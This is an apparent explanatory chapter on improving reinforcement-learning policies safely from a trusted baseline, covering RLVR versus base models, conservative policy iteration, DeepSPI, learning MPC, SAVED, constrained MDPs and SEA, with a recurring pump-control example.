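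Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly they choose among possible answers. Near zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by training models to predict moves in online chess games, using only players rated below a set limit. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where sampling would sometimes have produced a blunder.

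A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves are less varied, so a vote has fewer individual errors to cancel. They measured less variety in that dataset, though this doesn't prove the explanation. They also stress that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalization. In its tests with simulated experts, diverse data also helped.

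Voting can make a copy safer by removing rare mistakes. If one operator in a hundred occasionally closes the valve fast by mistake, a copy that follows the majority never does. But if most operators make the same mistake, the copy makes it every time. The pump's operator vents a little 70 percent of the time, so a copy that always takes the most common action gets 0.50, less than the baseline's 0.53.

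Combining records can also do harm when the demonstrators had different aims. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) studies methods that label each recorded action with an outcome it later led to, then imitate the actions that led to the desired outcome. The paper shows that this amounts to averaging the policies for all the tasks, then giving more weight to actions with higher value for the task at hand.

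For example, suppose a robot's policy for job A takes action a 90 percent of the time and action b otherwise. Its policy for job B does the reverse. On job A, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0.5, so the original policy earns 0.95. Averaging the two policies gives each action a probability of a half. Weighting by reward then raises the probability of action a to only two-thirds, so the new policy earns 0.83. In a similar example by Eysenbach and colleagues, performance fell by about 13 percent. A larger dataset doesn't fix this, and repeating the procedure can make the policy worse each time.

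### Language models and their base models

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mainly makes their existing good answers more likely, as lowering the temperature does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the correct ones. The base model is the model before this training.

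In RLVR, the model keeps producing new attempts, so training isn't offline. But RLVR can only reward solutions that the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, eight attempts will all fail 99.2 percent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore give no signal to learn from, and argues that a training curriculum can overcome this.

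The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A policy that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the success rate to 0.01 percent, that chance drops to 2.5 percent, although pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point.

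Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, a base model could also solve nearly every problem that its RLVR model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems.

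Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark and found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found that training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve. That method adds new data from outside, as an engineer would for the pump.

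Others attribute the base models' lead to the choice of measure or to too little training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) includes the developers of ProRL (2025) in this group. Yang retested nine public models, including ProRL and four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model narrowly met the statistical threshold for a crossover, meaning that it beat its base model when given few attempts but fell behind when given many. It no longer met the threshold after a correction for testing several models. But such tests often lack the power to detect small losses. Length limits also distort the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off on 31 percent of its attempts, compared with 12 percent for the trained version.

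Yang then used a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 problems checked for overlap with the training data of one of the models. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Parameters | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
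| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Only the two smaller models show statistically supported losses. Averages also hide large changes on individual problems. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Most hard problems became easier across the models, but on 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve, the models came to repeat the same wrong answer. These problems account for the later losses.

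In Yang's own training runs from a single base model, all four RLVR versions fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by supervised learning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

The evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports neither extreme. RLVR greatly raises the success rate on some problems that the base model almost never solves, so "sharpening" is too simple a description. It is harder to show that RLVR produces solutions the base model couldn't produce at all, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), subtitled "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", takes an intermediate view. Most of these tests used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and they can't show what longer training does to much larger models.

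### How closely training held to the base model

These results don't measure how much performance a policy loses by staying close to a trusted one, because the training barely enforced closeness. Yue and colleagues removed the KL penalty when they compared six algorithms. In a separate run, they added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower.

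The penalty itself can't explain that drop. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the exact optimum under a KL penalty of weight β changes a problem's success probability from p to q, where

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

At β = 0.001, the odds of success rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. An ideal learner would solve almost every problem that the base model ever solves and do worse on none. Real training falls short because it samples few attempts at each problem and has to use one network for all of them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models how problems share strategies and proves that once strategies have specialized, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

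Even if training only amplified what a base model already does, that would not make it safe, because the pump's one-in-a-million mistake became routine under a weak KL penalty.

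## Improving in repeated small steps from a safe start

A fixed log limits how far a policy can improve, but an operator who can run each new policy can also collect a better log. The operator improves the policy a little, deploys it, records what happens and repeats. Suppose the pump's controller continues to choose bypass in 1 percent of decisions for ten rounds of 1,000 decisions each. The bypass records grow from 10 to about 110, and their average falls from a lucky 0.80 to about 0.48, so even a learner that picks the highest average no longer chooses bypass. In tasks with many states, each new policy also reaches situations that the old one seldom reached.

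The two closing actions still have no records after ten rounds, because no policy in the sequence has tried them. A learner needs some assumption to justify trying actions its log doesn't cover. Every round also adds its own chance of error.

### Why a small step limits the loss

An ordinary learner replaces its policy with one that takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state. If the estimates are wrong by up to e, the new policy can be worse than the old one by 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this is 1.98. That is more than the full range of values, so the new policy could be as bad as the worst possible policy.

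Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed mixing the two policies instead. Their method, conservative policy iteration, follows the new policy π′ with a small probability α and the current policy π otherwise:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π′(a | s)

The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action once, and then return to the current policy, than to follow the current policy throughout. Let A be the average advantage of π′ in the states that the current policy visits, and let ε be the largest size of its average advantage in any single state. The guarantee is

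V(π_new) − V(π) ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) × ( A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)) )

The proof depends on when the new policy first takes an action from π′. Until then, it visits the same states as the old policy, where A measures the gain correctly. By step t, it has taken at least one action from π′ with probability 1 − (1 − α)^t, or about αt when α is small, and it may then be in states where π′ does badly. This kind of loss requires one action from π′ to reach such a state and another once there, so it grows with α², while the gain grows with α.

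For γ = 0.95, A = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a step of 0.01 guarantees a gain of at least 0.007. A step of 0.02 could lose 0.004, and replacing the policy outright gives no useful guarantee. If ε is unknown and rewards are at most R, a step of (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. In the example, the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 per round, so raising the value from 0.5 to 0.6 could take 80 rounds.

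Kakade and Langford assume that the learner can start its runs in a wide range of states. They guarantee improvement for runs from those states, but note that performance from the real starting states doesn't always improve as well. A simulator can start in any state, but nobody can put a working plant into a dangerous state to test the policy.

The guarantee also needs accurate values for nearly every state and action. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, point out that this requirement fails with neural networks, even though two of the most widely used algorithms, TRPO and PPO, derive from conservative policy iteration. They fix this by using value estimates that never fall from one round to the next. No estimate may exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows, which makes it a lower bound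 on the policy's true value. A new policy can still be worse than the last, but its value can't fall below this bound. The exact method has to check the condition for every state and action. With neural networks on simulated robots, the estimates were often, but not always, below the measured returns.

In *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) define safety as steady improvement. They choose the size of each update, and the number of runs used to estimate it, so that performance improves with high probability. They argue that if the first policy is safe, every later policy is safe too. This assumes that the reward captures every kind of harm. The pump's reward doesn't meet that assumption when it leaves out worn seals.

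### DeepSPI

Many learners plan with a neural-network model of their environment, called a world model, which is reliable only in regions the current policy visits. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region the policy almost never visits. The true rewards there are all negative, so a planner that relies on the model makes the policy worse.

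Their remedy is to search only a neighbourhood of the current policy. Every density ratio must lie between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2, and an action with zero probability must stay at zero. The true improvement is then at least the improvement that the world model predicts, minus

ζ = L × (e_R/γ + K e_P) × ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

L is the average length of an episode, and e_R and e_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states. K depends on how sharply the model's predictions vary between similar states, and D is the largest density ratio. The errors are averages over the current policy's experience, so the learner can estimate them without visiting every state.

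D must stay below 1/γ, so at γ = 0.99 no update can multiply an action's probability by more than about 1.01. With the matching limit on decreases, moving the pump's controller from venting a lot 29 percent of the time to 99 percent would take about 440 updates. The model must also be extremely accurate. With 100-step episodes, D = 1.005 and perfect predictions of the next state, an average reward error of 0.001 makes ζ about 30, while the highest possible return is only 63 if rewards are at most 1.

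For tasks with finitely many states, Delgrange and colleagues also prove that repeated updates with exact values improve the policy steadily and approach the best possible one. The proof requires the first policy to give every action some probability in every state. In the pump example, such a policy would sometimes close the valve fast from the start. If the baseline never closes the valve, both closing actions stay at zero probability, so later policies never burst the pipe but also never include slow closing.

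The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, doesn't enforce the neighbourhood strictly. Like PPO, it removes the incentive to move a density ratio outside the permitted range. It also subtracts the world model's errors from each action's advantage, which discourages updates that would make the model less accurate.

A small maze shows why the model matters. Two corridors end in similar-looking squares, and moving up from the last square earns a bonus in one corridor and a heavy penalty in the other. PPO's network treated the two squares as the same state, so its best option was to avoid moving up, which gave a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to tell the squares apart and reached a return of about 8.

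On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and DeepMDP, which trains a world model without restricting its effect on the policy. These results give little evidence about whether DeepSPI avoids catastrophes, because the scores measure how well the agents played and losing a game during training did no harm.

### Keeping a known way back

Another approach is to let the learner leave familiar states only if it has a plan for returning to them. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Its weakness is that a short plan can end in a trap, such as a bend that the car is approaching too fast. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, avoid such traps as follows:

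1. Complete the task once in any safe way, for instance by driving a race car round the track very slowly.
2. Store every state from the run, with the cost of finishing from there.
3. On the next run, find the cheapest short plan that obeys the constraints and ends in a stored state. Count the stored cost of finishing as part of the plan's cost.
4. Take the plan's first action, then plan again from the new state.
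5. When the run succeeds, add its states to the store.

To prove safety, suppose each plan has ten steps and ends in a state from which an earlier run continued safely. After the controller takes the first step, nine are left, and the earlier run supplies a tenth. The controller therefore always has at least one valid plan, and performance on the task never gets worse from one run to the next. The car can still try a tighter line through a bend if the plan ends in a stored state, and each successful run adds states to the safe region.

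The controller evaluates an untried step with a model that Rosolia and Borrelli assume is exact. The proof fails under random disturbances, because the car may not arrive where the controller planned. In *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019), the controller instead stores regions in which it can stay despite the disturbances, rather than single states.

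*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to robots whose dynamics are unknown in advance. SAVED trains five neural networks, initially on demonstrations, to predict the robot's movements. It simulates each plan many times and rejects the plan if too many simulations break a constraint. It also rejects any plan that might not end close to a state from an earlier successful run.

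A da Vinci surgical robot used SAVED to learn to wrap thread for a knot. It started from 100 slow demonstrations and had to keep its arm within a centimetre of their paths. In about an hour of training, more than 75 percent of the first 50 attempts succeeded. The finished policy tied the knot in all 20 trials. Its average cost, which reflects the time taken, was 21.9, compared with 34 for the demonstrations.

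The robot occasionally broke the constraint while learning. SAVED accepted plans that broke it in up to 20 percent of simulations, which is reasonable when a mistake means only a failed practice knot. Use on a patient would need a far stricter threshold. Twenty successes are also too few to show that failures are rare. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

### Starting from a policy with room to spare

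If a trusted policy is safer than it needs to be, the learner can use that margin to explore. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from a policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the permitted limit τ. The learner runs this policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. In each later episode, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

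The optimism favors unfamiliar actions. The pessimism adds a large cost to those actions, so the learner can give them only a small probability at first. As records accumulate, the added cost shrinks and the learner can use the harmless ones more often. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The total reward lost while learning is roughly proportional to 1/(τ − c₀), so halving the margin τ − c₀ roughly doubles the loss.

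The first phase can be extremely long. For example, one problem might have 25 states, 4 actions and ten-step episodes, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. The cost limit is 2, and the trusted policy has a cost of 1. If this policy visits the states equally often and always takes the same action in each, then at δ = 0.05 the learner must repeat it for about 25 billion episodes before trying anything else.

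"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost stays within the limit, so catastrophes can still happen. Costs can't be negative, so a policy's expected cost can be strictly below the limit only if the limit is above zero. If the pump's limit were one burst per 1,000 decisions, the learner could choose fast closing with a small probability to find out what it does, and the pipe would burst even though every expected cost stayed within the limit.

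*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) keeps the trusted policy as a fallback during each run. Before the learner acts, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the trusted policy from then on. If the limit is 10 and the run has already cost 4, the learner may act when the discounted estimate is 5, but the trusted policy acts instead when it is 7. The learner can thus visit states that the trusted policy would avoid, but the trusted policy must be able to take over safely from any of them. Mentors must likewise be able to take over safely when an agent hands them an unfamiliar situation.

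The pessimistic estimate depends on which environments are still plausible. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly sample many possible versions of the environment's dynamics and allow only policies that stay below the cost limit by a small margin in all of them. If each sample has a 1 percent chance of being close to the true dynamics, about 300 samples give a 95 percent chance that at least one is. The guarantee then covers all episodes jointly. It assumes that the true dynamics are smooth, with a known bound, and that at least one policy is safe in every environment considered plausible at the start.

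They also tested a neural-network version that made 60 decisions a second to drive a remote-controlled race car round a pile of tyres. The learner started from recorded drives and improved through its own driving. Over three training runs, it earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within the limit on kinetic energy lost in collisions. A version that relied on the networks' average prediction lost more energy in collisions. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and hitting a tyre is a mild failure, so the test is evidence that the approach can work on a fast machine but not that it prevents rare disasters.

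### Waiting for clear evidence

When each decision produces its reward immediately, the learner can improve in rounds without a model of the environment. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes an algorithm called SEA for tasks such as ranking search results. SEA learns a new policy from the current policy's log. It deploys the new policy only when a lower confidence bound on its value is at least as high as an upper bound on the current policy's value. After deployment, the new policy generates the log, which can then include rankings that users had rarely seen.

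This test is hard to pass. The pump candidate that vents a lot 99 percent of the time would need about 38,000 logged decisions, partly because the bounds account for the rarest action in the log. In simulated searches with nearly random clicks, SEA never deployed a new policy on two of three datasets, although less cautious learners improved safely on both. A version without confidence bounds never fell below the baseline in any test and often improved sooner, but the tests may not have included the bad luck that the bounds guard against.

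The methods differ most in how they justify a step that nobody has tried:

| Method | What makes an untried step acceptable |
|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | The estimated advantages are accurate, and the step is small |
| DeepSPI | The world model is accurate near the current policy |
| Learning model predictive control | The model is exact, and the plan returns to a visited state |
| SAVED | The learned model is good enough, and states close to visited ones are safe |
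| Liu and colleagues' method | The trusted policy leaves room for the worst plausible cost |
| Wendl and colleagues' method | The trusted policy can take over safely from any state |
| Vignola and colleagues' method | The step is safe in every sampled version of the dynamics |
| SEA | The logged probabilities are correct, and the old records still apply |

### Risk adds up over the rounds

SEA's guarantee fails with probability at most 10 percent at any one time, but this bound doesn't cover all the rounds together. Daedalus, the repeated test of Thomas and colleagues, has the same limitation. If each of twenty rounds has up to a 5 percent chance of a bad approval, those chances can add up to 100 percent, so there is no joint guarantee. Even if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad approval is up to 64 percent.

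To keep the total failure probability at 5 percent, each of the twenty rounds may have a failure probability δ of only 0.25 percent. The number of records needed typically grows with ln(2/δ), so going from 5 to 0.25 percent requires only about 1.8 times as much data per round. Kakade and Langford's proof divides the failure probability in this way among all the rounds that their algorithm could need. An operator who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can allow round k a failure probability of 5%/(k(k + 1)). This gives 2.5 percent to the first round and 0.012 percent to the twentieth, and the total never exceeds 5 percent.

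Permitted losses also add up. If each round may lose ζ = 0.01 relative to the previous one, twenty rounds can lose 0.2 even though every round met its guarantee. The operator can prevent this by comparing every candidate with the original baseline, which keeps the total loss within 0.01. But once the policy has improved from 0.53 to 0.60, a candidate at 0.52 could still pass, so it makes sense to compare candidates with both the baseline and the best policy so far. The operator may also need to run the baseline occasionally, because the plant changes and old records of the baseline's performance go out of date.

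The changes allowed at each step multiply over repeated steps. In the 440 small updates that would teach the pump's controller to vent a lot, an action that the reward wrongly favours could become about 83 times as likely. A mistake that the operator makes once in a million decisions would then happen about 83 times in a million, and after about 1,300 such updates it could make up half of all decisions. Limiting how far the controller can move from the original baseline would stop this drift, but it would also limit the improvement.

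### When progress stops

More rounds don't help if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state. Someone has to decide to try another action, and their reason for believing it is safe has to come from outside the log.

Learning can be too slow even when the policy tries every action. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead backwards and the only reward is at the far end. A policy that chooses at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the reward. Until then, a learner that relies on its own experience has no evidence that any change to the policy would help.

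A learner that improves in small steps can also miss a better policy because unsafe ones lie in between. Suppose the pump can vent safely at up to 2 litres a second or at more than 5, but the rates in between shake the pipe until it breaks. A learner that starts at 1 litre and raises the rate gradually must stop at 2, even if 6 would earn far more. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal performance therefore covers only policies that the learner can reach from its safe start through a continuous series of safe policies. An engineer who knows that 6 litres is safe can solve this by giving the learner a second starting policy at that rate.
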